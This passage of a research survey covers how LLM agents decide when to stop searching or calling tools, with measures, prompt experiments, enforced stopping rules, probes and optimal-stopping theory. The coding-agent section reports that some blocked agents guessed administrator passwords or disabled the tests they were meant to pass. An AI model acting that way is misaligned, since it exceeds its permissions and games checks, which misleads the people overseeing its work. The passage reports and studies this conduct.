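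With 100 runs of each kind, an agent that answers in 60 of the unbroken runs and 10 of the interrupted ones has a Δ of +0.50. Time cannot explain the difference, so the agent is responding to the longer streak of useless results. Δ is zero for an agent that always answers at its sixth action, because it answers in all 200 runs, and for one that waits for the deadline, because it answers in none of them at this step. An agent that answers in 5 unbroken and 30 interrupted runs has a Δ of −0.25, so its answers tend to follow something useful it found earlier. That can be sensible, because the useful result may have been enough, but it shows that accumulated failure is not what makes the agent stop.

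The full measure pools the decisions after three, four, five and six results:

Δ = Σ_t w_t (p_t − q_t) / Σ_t w_t, with w_t = m_t n_t / (m_t + n_t).

Here p_t and q_t are the shares of unbroken and interrupted runs in which the agent answers after t results, and m_t and n_t are the numbers of such runs. The weights are larger for steps with many runs of both kinds. The measure leaves out the final action, when every agent has its last chance to answer.

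All four open models had a negative Δ without intervention, between −0.02 and −0.11. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates the effects of useful evidence and of failure separately, to check that answers based on useful evidence were not masking a response to failure. Each additional useless result lowered the small models' probability of answering by 0.01 to 0.02.

Δ can miss agents that stop late. A simulated agent that stops after seven useless results in a row scores zero, because an eight-action run ends before Δ can register the stop. The real agents might also have needed that many useless results before stopping, but runs with 16 actions make this unlikely for two of them. In those runs, with a dead source, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 16 of 300 questions and Qwen3-8B answered 13.

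### What the prompts changed

If the agents were missing some piece of information, supplying it should make them decide when to stop based on the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tried supplying several different pieces of information on the same 300 questions. The table gives overall success, with Δ in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
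| Left alone | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| May answer from memory | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Stated budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Stated rule | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
| Stated price per call | 32.6% (−0.18) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
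| Visible count | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | not tested |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

**Permission to answer from memory.** An agent may assume that it must not answer without evidence. Telling the models that they could answer from memory barely affected the success of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B began to stop early, but it did so regardless of what its searches returned. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Its success with a dead source rose from 0.7% to 20.0%, but its overall success fell.

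**A stated budget.** The base prompt gave no limit and did not say that a missing answer counted as wrong, so endless searching was not clearly a mistake. The budget prompt stated both, still allowed answers from memory, and added a countdown similar to the Budget Tracker's. The small models now answered far more often, but with a dead source, they waited until the last possible action to give 51 to 79% of their answers.

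Qwen3-32B behaved differently, usually answering around its sixth action. It answered just as often at the same step when an earlier result had been useful (Δ = 0.00), which indicates that it was stopping based on the number of steps taken. The simpler test had made it seem to have learned from failure, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The stated-rule prompt told the agent to answer from its own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the rule, and their Δ was about a quarter of what it was when the harness enforced the same rule. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on 200 questions, also followed the rule only partly and scored 5 points lower than when the harness enforced it.

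With a **penalty per call**, the agent earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.05 for each search or lookup. The small models still waited for the deadline, and their success was about the same as with the budget alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better, answering nearly every question with a dead source and reaching 66.3% overall, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule on the same questions. Its decision to stop did not depend on the evidence. Part of its lead may come from a fix to the output format, since the earlier runs had lost a few percent of their answers to formatting errors and cut-off text.

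An agent might judge each result correctly but lose track of how many have failed. The harness therefore wrote each judgment and a running count of failures into the context, and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed negative for all three small models. Qwen2.5-7B's success rose sharply, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to early answers that ignored the count.

**A backup tool.** An agent loses less by giving up on a search tool if it has another one. In a separate experiment, the agent had a second search tool that never failed, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool was dead, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, often after the first useless result. Switching that early is reasonable when a good alternative exists. Qwen2.5-7B had switched on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%.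 Llama-3.1-8B answered 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% when its main tool worked. Disabling the main tool after five results were judged useless raised its accuracy from 5% to 22%.

### When the harness applies the rule

Under the enforced rule, the harness decides when the agent stops searching. After each result, it asks for the one-word judgment on a copy of the conversation and counts consecutive results judged useless. After five in a row, it withdraws search and lookup for that turn and tells the agent to answer.

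The rule automatically makes Δ positive because Δ measures the same behavior the rule requires. Δ stays near +0.33 rather than 1 because it also covers steps before the fifth result, when the rule cannot apply. The increase in success is more informative: 2.6 to 9.7 points across all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With a dead source, Claude Haiku 4.5's share of correct answers rose from 0 to 38%.

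These figures are for a source that never works, first with 8 actions and then with 16. Doubling the number of actions shows the difference between a rule tied to the evidence and a prompt about the deadline.

| Model | Calls, stated budget | Success, stated budget | Calls, enforced rule | Success, enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% | 2.8 → 2.8 | 10.0% → 9.3% |
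| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% | 5.1 → 5.2 | 14.3% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% | 5.1 → 5.5 | 15.3% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% | 5.0 → 5.0 | 26.7% → 29.0% |

With a stated budget, the small models made roughly twice as many calls, typically answering at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, but did no better. Under the enforced rule, the number of calls hardly changed.

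However, the judgments required three to five extra model calls per question. If each call took as much computation as a search, the rule would be less efficient than the stated budget. Zhang and colleagues found a version that takes less computation, in which a simple program looks for keywords in the agent's written thoughts. Its success rate stayed within a point of the original rule's for three of the four open models. Qwen2.5-7B rarely writes down a judgment, so the program had little to detect.

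The agent's own judgment of whether a result is useful may not be necessary. A crude detector that flagged a result as useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well. Flagging results at random, equally often, did 1 to 3 points worse, so the timing of the flags matters, though modestly.

### Where a stated budget does better

On success rate alone, the enforced rule has no general advantage over telling the agent its limit. Qwen2.5-7B got 32.8% right with a stated budget and 23.7% with the rule. Its main fault was that it tended to answer too early, at its second action, after a single useless result. The rule corrects the opposite fault, searching too long, and cannot stop a model from answering early, whereas the budget prompt made this model wait. When the source recovered after one failure, the prompt raised the model's success from 16% to 41%, and the rule raised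 it only to 19%. For the other three open models, the overall difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

Waiting for the deadline is also sound if calls cost nothing and the limit is fixed, because the source could still recover before then. The case for the enforced rule therefore depends on calls costing something or the limit being generous. Combining the two methods worked at least as well as either alone, within the study's margin of 5 points.

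There is more reason to doubt the threshold of five. Zhang and colleagues chose it using 100 practice questions with the same failure patterns, in which a source that had failed four times in a row never recovered. When they tested sources that recovered after five failures, just when the rule removes the tool, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% without the rule to 19.7% with it, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 42.7% to 29.0%. Operators of a real search engine don't know how long its runs of failures last, so they would have to tune the threshold on their own data.

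*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, from earlier in 2026, uses a related rule with a graded score. It estimates how much each result contributes and stops the search when the score stays below a threshold for a set number of steps in a row. It can also push the agent to continue when recent results have been valuable but the model is still unsure of the correct answer. That second check requires knowing the correct answer in advance, as in training. An enforced rule of this kind could address stopping too early as well as too late, but it has several thresholds to tune instead of one.

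### Fresh questions and harder failures

Zhang and colleagues defined Δ after seeing earlier results on their test questions, so they could have chosen a measure that fit those results. They therefore wrote down their predictions before running the main conditions on 300 questions they had never used. All nineteen tests of those predictions passed. The four open models again had a negative Δ without the enforced rule, and the rule raised overall success by 3.0 to 6.1 points.

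The pattern also held on FEVER, where the agent must mark claims as supported or refuted. The rule improved scores much more there, by 13 to 20 points, but a random guess is right half the time, so anything that gets an answer from an agent that would otherwise give none will raise the score.

Each question had only ten paragraphs to search, and a paragraph about an unrelated subject is unusually easy to recognize as a failed result. Two harder versions used on-topic text. One returned only the question's own misleading paragraphs, and the other returned the question's pages with the key sentences removed. The open models judged these results useless less consistently, 76 to 97% of the time. After five such judgments, they answered on 2 to 23% of questions, so the gap narrowed but remained. With the key sentences removed, the stated budget outperformed the enforced rule on all four models.

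Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, provide a check at a more realistic scale. They used an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and removed the ones that could answer the question. The search tool still returned its closest matches, and the agents could search up to eight times. These are the results on 300 HotpotQA questions:

| Agent | Searches per question | Said it did not know | Wrong or hedged answer | Right from memory |
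|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.4 | 12% | 84% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 41% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.1 | 2% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 2% | 50% | 41% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 again searched for a long time. Qwen3-8B did not, although it had used nearly all its actions on a dead source in the smaller experiment. One likely reason is that the closest matches in a large index look plausible. Across all the agents, 65% of wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage. The two studies also used different prompts and tool formats, so whether a given model searches too long or gives up too soon depends partly on the setup. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* cannot show how common either error is in practice.

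Chandradevan and colleagues then had the tool return a message that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it did not know on 80% of the questions, up from 41%, but it did not search less, still averaging 6.4 searches. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 continued to answer, often from memory.

### Larger models and longer runs

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. Its individual judgments were missing, so Zhang and colleagues compared sources that had failed from the start with sources that had failed from the third result on. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer after the longer failure. With a dead source, it answered 69 of 100 questions unaided. But on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced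 rule took effect, the unaided model had used up all its actions. The rule raised its success with a dead source from 40% to 51%, though the overall gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance. With only 100 questions, the result suggests that stronger models may behave differently. Newer Claude models were not tested.

More reasoning did not reliably produce the same behavior. When Qwen3-32B wrote extended reasoning before each action, it answered 97% of the questions with a dead source, compared with 11% without it. But on 47% of the questions whose source would have recovered after two failures, it answered before seeing any real result. Its average success on four patterns still rose from 46.4% to 54.0%, since an early guess often scored better than no answer.

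Search-R1 was trained with a reward for correct final answers. When its source stopped helping, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching to the end on 45%. Comparing runs at the same step, a longer series of failed searches did not make it more likely to answer. It also judged 89% of real results useless, so its judgments of search results are unreliable.

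Longer research runs show a related form of waste, in which the source still works but further searches add little. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) asked seven research agents for a provisional answer at each step, on a side branch that did not affect the run. Most came close to their final accuracy after several steps and then kept searching. In one example, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent did not deliver it until step 23. Two agents, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR, kept improving gradually, so an early cutoff would have lowered their accuracy.

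A controller added to the agent tracks how many of the question's conditions the agent has covered and how many of the retrieved documents are new, then lets the agent continue, redirects it or stops it. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with known supporting documents, the controller cut searches by an average of 14 per question, and accuracy rose by an average of 3%. The accuracy gain may come from redirecting searches rather than from stopping earlier.

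### Coding agents that cannot finish

The gap between evidence and action also appears outside search. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software bugs to fix and then blocked the work, for example by making the source files read-only. In six kinds of blocked task, the agent could not make progress without outside help. For each kind, the researchers specified in advance what an agent had to observe before it had enough evidence to stop. When the files were read-only, the agent had to have an edit refused, then either check who owned the file or have an attempt to change its permissions refused.

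The agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of these runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Chen and colleagues helped these agents a great deal by adding a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the average number of calls after sufficient evidence fell to 17.5. The agents could already end a run by reporting unverified work, so the new tool may have helped by making stopping look like an acceptable result. A search agent that has to guess an answer doesn't have that option.

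Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often ran to the limit without the new tool and improved most with it. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit with or without the tool, but it still reduced their extra calls. Qwen3-Coder-30B also rarely reached the limit, but it requested help in only about a fifth of blocked runs. For this model, the researchers set the harness to detect telltale sequences of errors and insert a reminder to review what work was still possible. On a separate set of tasks, accepted requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The harness removed the block after each accepted request, and the share of blocked tasks that the agent then repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

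The handoff tool also led to some runs stopping too early. When the block was temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls, GPT-5.6 Terra requested help nine times without having changed any code. Its success rate on recoverable tasks fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though a drop of that size could be due to chance.

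## Calls made when no tool was needed

An agent also wastes calls when it uses a tool to look up or compute something the model could have answered correctly by itself. In these cases, the agent chooses between zero calls and one before it has any result to judge.

### The tool overuse rate

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measured this habit by giving models the same questions twice. The first time, the model has no tools, and α is the share of questions it gets right. The second time, it may use tools, and β is the share of those correctly answered questions on which it makes at least one call. The tool overuse rate is

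O = α · β.

If a model can solve 80 of 100 questions unaided and calls a tool on 60 of those 80, then α is 0.8, β is 0.75 and the rate is 60%.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the overuse rate was 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.3% for Mistral-7B, although the prompt told both to use tools only when necessary. Mistral's rate was lower partly because it solved only about 51% of the problems unaided, compared with Llama's 82%, so it had fewer chances to overuse a tool. Dividing each rate by the model's unaided score gives β, the share of problems it could solve unaided on which it still called a tool. This is roughly 60% for Mistral and 80% for Llama. A model that could solve nothing unaided would have an overuse rate of zero even if it called a tool every time. The rate also leaves out calls that a model needed and didn't make, which Qian and colleagues saw in larger models such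 as GPT-4o.

They also gave two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had already solved without tools. XAgent made 35 calls to its file system, 7 to run Python code and 2 to its user interface. AgentGPT made 16 calls to run code. In one case XAgent saved results unnecessarily, and in another AgentGPT called its code-writing tool after it had produced the answer. The agents took about ten times as long as the GPT model alone. In other tests, a model ran code to work out 30 × 40 / 2 "to ensure the accuracy" of the result. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) describes such calls as redundant, and uses "irrelevant" for calls to a tool that cannot help with the task.

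Qian and colleagues' remedy, also called SMART, trains models on worked solutions in which each step states why the model's own knowledge is enough or why the step needs a tool. On GSM8K, the overuse rate fell to 37.8% for Llama and 15.8% for Mistral. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Llama's rate hardly changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%.

### Tasks with a known need for tools

GSM8K has no problems that are impossible without a tool, so it cannot show whether a model that calls less often has become more selective. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark for this purpose, called When2Tool. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and tasks, in three categories:

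| What the model must judge | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it can compute the answer | 20 + 20 | multiply an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one |
| Whether it has the fact | the capital of France | the year of an invented treaty |
| Whether it can follow every step | the output of a one-line program | the output of a loop with over a hundred steps |

Each category has five environments that test a single decision and one in which three calls depend on each other. Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. To check the difficulty levels, Sun and colleagues had six open models answer without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

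The models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single-decision tasks when they had tools available and no instruction about using them. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. It can solve about three-quarters of these without tools, so many of the calls were unnecessary. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the easy tasks, but this is weaker evidence of overuse because it can solve only 37% of them without tools.

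### Telling the model to use fewer tools

Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" removed an average of just 0.06 calls per task. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly greatly reduced the number of calls some models made. Qwen3-4B's calls fell from 2,118 to 484, but its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 70.7%.

The instruction makes the model less likely to call a tool but does not specify which tasks can be done without one. Across the six models, it removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, so the models were somewhat selective, but not nearly enough. A model that skips the tool usually still gets an easy task right but almost always gets a hard one wrong. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell at a rate of 17 points for each call removed per easy task and 42 points for each call removed per hard task.

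But the same instruction left Qwen3-32B's accuracy nearly unchanged, and both Llama models became slightly more accurate while making fewer calls.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. For some Qwen models, cutting calls on easy tasks then did less harm, but the models still skipped calls that hard tasks needed. The Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then did not produce a valid call, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2%.

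### Reading the need for a tool from the model's internals

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. For each model, Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe, a small separate program that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict whether the model needs a tool. Their method, Probe&Prefill, uses this prediction to steer the model's decision about whether to call one.

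1. The model attempts 900 training tasks without tools. Each task it gets wrong receives the label 1 (tool needed), and each task it gets right receives the label 0.
2. For each task, the researchers record the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, from all layers. For Qwen3-4B, this gives a list x of 94,720 numbers.
3. They fit a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, so that p = σ((w · x + b)/T) is high for tasks with label 1 and low for the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and T, which they set to 2, makes the predictions less extreme.
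4. When a new task arrives, the probe computes p just before the model writes its first word. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so this adds less than a millisecond.
5. If p is below a threshold τ, the harness begins the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question."
6. The model continues from that sentence, and can still do the opposite.

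Prefilling means writing the start of a model's reply for it. It works because models tend to continue text consistently, so when the opening introduces a direct answer, the model usually gives one.

Given two new tasks, one that needed a tool and one that did not, the probes ranked them correctly 89 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

With τ at 0.5, the method removed 38% of tool calls on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The averages hide large differences between models:

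| Model | Accuracy, default | Calls, default | Accuracy, with probe | Calls, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 2,709 | 88.3% | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 2,118 | 88.5% | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 2,211 | 92.4% | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 2,404 | 90.1% | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 3,708 | 69.7% | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 4,377 | 88.3% | 2,871 |

An operator can also skip more calls by raising the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, Qwen3-4B made 1,707 calls and got 90.4% right, which is fewer calls and higher accuracy than with the default. At 0.9, it made 657 calls, but accuracy fell to 74.7%.

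The Llama results support the probe less strongly. Llama-3.3-70B made about 2,800 to 3,000 calls at every threshold, with accuracy between 88% and 90%. The wording of the prefilled sentence had little effect, so the model's improvement probably came from having any such sentence and not from the probe's predictions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the plain instruction to use tools sparingly worked much better than the probe, with 81.4% accuracy and 2,868 calls. Sun and colleagues could control both models by prefilling the opening characters of a tool call or a final answer, which the model cannot undo. But on the 70B model, this cut accuracy to 56.0% at a threshold of 0.5.

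### The probe on search questions

Sun and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B on six sets of factual questions from Search-o1, a framework for agents that search while they reason. Searches fell most on the 2WikiMultihopQA set, by 56%, from 670 to 297 for 250 questions. Accuracy on that set rose from 36.4% to 39.2%, but the difference could be due to chance.

A prompt that made tool use mandatory achieved nearly as much, with the same model making only 312 searches on these questions and getting 36.0% right. On HotpotQA, the model made 802 searches by default, 404 with the probe and 367 with the mandatory prompt. Because the prompt required a search, it must have saved calls by shortening runs that would have searched repeatedly. The probe may have saved calls on these questions in a similar way. Sun and colleagues picked the best of five thresholds for each set after seeing the results, which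 makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

The probe did less well on the other sets. On Natural Questions, it removed 6% of searches and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, the mandatory prompt matched the probe's accuracy with fewer searches.

The probe was less accurate on these questions too. Probes trained on each set ranked pairs correctly 64 to 84% of the time. Hard tasks in When2Tool often look hard because they contain huge numbers or a long program, and a probe could partly be detecting that. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. The second probe did somewhat worse than the original at a similar number of calls (82.2% accuracy compared with 84.8%), but the researchers do not rule out that the original also relies on such cues.

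The method requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell models through an API generally do not provide. It also requires tasks with known answers and new labels for every model. A developer without that access can ask the model how confident it is that it can answer without tools, and prefill its response accordingly. On Qwen3-4B, this gave 82.4% accuracy with 0.52 calls per task, while the probe gave 84.8% with 0.46.

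### Why an internal signal may not lead to the right action

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a stricter definition of need in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four small open models made the wrong choice about whether to use a tool on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions.

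Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38% of the arithmetic problems and missed necessary ones on fewer than 4%. Llama-3.2-3B mostly made the opposite error, missing necessary calls on 39% and making unnecessary ones on 15%, so a general instruction to make fewer calls would have made it worse.

Cheng and colleagues' probes worked well on arithmetic and less well on factual questions, where the wording gives little clue to the difficulty. In the two models whose choices they compared with the probe's predictions, the probe was right about whether a tool was needed in most of the cases where the model chose wrongly. They call this a knowing-doing gap. "Knowing" may be too strong a word, because a probe trained on the correct labels can extract information that the model never uses. In the last layers, the pattern that predicted the need for a tool was almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted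 a call.

They then used the probe to force or block the token that begins a tool call. Wrong choices fell by 61 to 77% on arithmetic and by 35 to 45% on factual questions. These figures measure agreement with the labels, not how many more answers were right.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that models tended to call a tool even when their internal signals for and against a call were equally strong. Correcting for this bias raised accuracy on tasks that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of six models.

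### A needed call that does not help

A model that cannot answer by itself may still gain nothing from a tool, so *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a separate paper with the same main title) distinguishes need from utility. Need depends on how well the model does without the tool. Utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and it can be negative.

GPT-OSS-120B described 500 people, things and other entities from real chat logs, with and without a web search. Searching improved 44% of the descriptions that were poor or middling without it, but worsened 32% of those that were already good. Using a calculator can also make answers worse. Llama-3.2-3B often failed to use the calculator's output properly, and scored 2% on a set of arithmetic word problems when it called the calculator on 97% of them. When researchers limited the calls to 20% of the problems,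 the model scored 14%.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, did no better when it chose whether to search. It scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself, searching 32% of the time. Picking the better of the two answers for each entity would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39% of entities. An agent could not reliably reach 0.94, because this selection uses both scores after the fact and so also benefits from random variation between answers. Still, GPT-5.5 searched about that often and gained nothing, so it must often have chosen the wrong entities to search for.

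Wu and colleagues also trained probes on the model's hidden states to predict need and utility. The need probes were usually more accurate than the model's own statement about whether it needed help, but the utility probes were unreliable. Hidden states can carry information about what the model can do, but the value of a search also depends on pages the model has not yet seen.

### Questions that have no answer

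No amount of searching will reveal who won a World Cup that has not taken place. For such questions, the right response is to abstain, by admitting that the answer is unknown, correcting a false assumption or asking what the user means. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for topic and length. The averages were:

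| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correct response | 382 | 765 |

GPT-4o-mini was asked to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, it replied that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two lizards, the Australian and the Chinese water dragon, and explained that they might eat the rat. When Kimi-K2 could not search, it answered that Atlantis has no accepted location, but when it could search, it gave coordinates in Mauritania.

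The last row of the table is a measure that Xie and colleagues call tokens per correctness (TPC):

TPC = Σ_q (g_q + 0.25 x_q + 500 s_q) / (number of correct responses).

For each question q, g_q is the number of tokens the model writes, x_q the number it reads and s_q the number of searches. An appropriate abstention counts as correct. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice on each of 100 questions. The weighted total for each question is 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700. If 60 responses are correct, the TPC is 170,000 / 60, or about 2,833. Wrong responses raise the TPC because they add to the total but not to the number of correct responses.

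The value of 500 tokens per search is best read as a convention. At the prices Xie and colleagues cite ($5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens), one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. TPC calculated with that figure would rise much more when search is available.

A separate test raised the number of searches allowed to OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Overall accuracy rose from 57.4% with no searches to 59.9% with one and 60.9% with three, then was 60.1% with 19. Over the full range, TPC rose from 722 to more than 9,000, and abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

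To estimate how many searches were unnecessary, Xie and colleagues took the questions that six models got right and cut each run short at every earlier point. The models averaged 0.62 searches per question, about 70% more than the 0.36 that would have been enough. Since a search count is a whole number, an average of 0.36 means that at least 64% of these questions needed no search. As with the ideal policy for GPT-5.5, an agent could not have known at the time which searches were unnecessary.

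Search discourages abstention partly because documents rarely state that something is unknown. Only 13 to 22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. When all the documents did, the models abstained at least about 90% of the time, and when none did, they abstained less than 20% of the time. The questions in the two groups differ, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Adding artificial documents with such signs to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search tool seldom ranked them highly.

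Prompts had a larger effect. Telling six of the models that a question might be unanswerable raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and reduced TPC from 733 to 555, while correct answers fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised abstention further, to 63.4%. These prompts lowered accuracy far less than the instruction to use tools sparingly lowered Qwen3-4B's, perhaps because they describe which questions to leave unanswered.

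Half of the questions in this test were unanswerable, which is unlikely to match what users ask. Search raised accuracy by 13.3 points on answerable questions and lowered it by 7.0 points on unanswerable ones, so it would increase the number of correct responses as long as fewer than about two-thirds of questions were unanswerable. This calculation counts all errors equally, so an operator who considers an invented answer much worse than a missing one would have reason to restrict search at a lower share of unanswerable questions.

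## Weighing the next call against its cost

A general instruction to search less removes useful calls along with useless ones. A more selective approach is for the agent to make a call only if the expected improvement in its answer justifies the resources the call would use. Economists and statisticians studied this kind of problem, known as optimal stopping, long before LLM agents existed.

### Weitzman's boxes

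The economist Martin Weitzman described a well-known version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a prize inside, and knows each box's opening fee and the odds of each prize size. The searcher can open the boxes one at a time, stop at any point, and keep the best prize found.

Weitzman's solution gives every box a reservation value, which is the size of prize already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. For a box with fee c and unknown prize X, it is the number z for which

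E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average amount by which the box would improve on z, counting any prize below z as no improvement. The searcher opens the boxes from highest to lowest reservation value and stops once the best prize so far is at least as large as the reservation value of every unopened box.

Suppose box A costs 5 to open. It has a 20% chance of holding 100 and is otherwise empty. Its reservation value z solves 0.2 × (100 − z) = 5, so z = 75. Box B also costs 5 and certainly holds 60, so its reservation value is 55. The rule opens A first, although its average prize is 20, and opens B only if A is empty. This earns 59 on average, compared with 55 for opening only B.

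*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces tasks of this type for LLM agents. In one of them, an agent could inspect any of 14 options for a fee before claiming one. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the best option, worth 93.29, after two cheap inspections. It decided to look at a few more "to ensure I'm not missing a better option", but inspected all 14 and paid 134 in fees, for a net result of −40.71. After training on other kinds of task, the same model stopped after eight inspections that cost 27, claimed the same option and finished with 66.29.

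The six inspections that the trained model skipped would have cost 107 in total, or about 18 each, while the first eight averaged 3.4. An inspection that costs 18 and has a 10% chance of finding a better option breaks even only if that option is worth about 270.

Shen and colleagues present this pair of runs as an illustration. Across 100 tasks of this type, training raised the average score only from 0.31 to 0.38, where 1 means making the single best inspection in hindsight. No agent could reliably score 1, but the small gain suggests that training did not teach the model a dependable stopping rule.

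### The one-step rule

Weitzman's searcher keeps only one prize, whereas an agent usually combines the results of several calls into one answer. A simpler rule that also covers this case looks one call ahead. Let V_t be the expected quality of the answer if the agent stops after t calls, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c be the cost of the next call. The agent continues if

(V_{t+1} − V_t) / c ≥ λ,

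where λ is the price on cost, meaning how much answer quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. An operator can write such a price into the prompt, as in the experiment with a failing search tool, or into the reward during training.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each call subtracts 0.05. If the next call would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.76, the agent should make it, because the gain of 0.06 exceeds the penalty. If the call after that would raise the chance only to 0.79, the gain of 0.03 is smaller than the penalty, and the agent should answer. With this penalty, the operator accepts up to 20 calls for each additional correct answer. If a call costs two cents, the operator is valuing a correct answer at 40 cents.

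The one-step rule works well when each call adds less than the one before, but it fails when two calls are useless alone and give the answer only together. In the Apple Remote question, suppose that learning the name Front Row leaves the agent's chance of naming the right device at 0.10, and that searching for Front Row then raises it to 0.90. The first call adds nothing, so the rule stops the agent before it makes either call, even though the two together would add 0.80 at a cost of 0.10.

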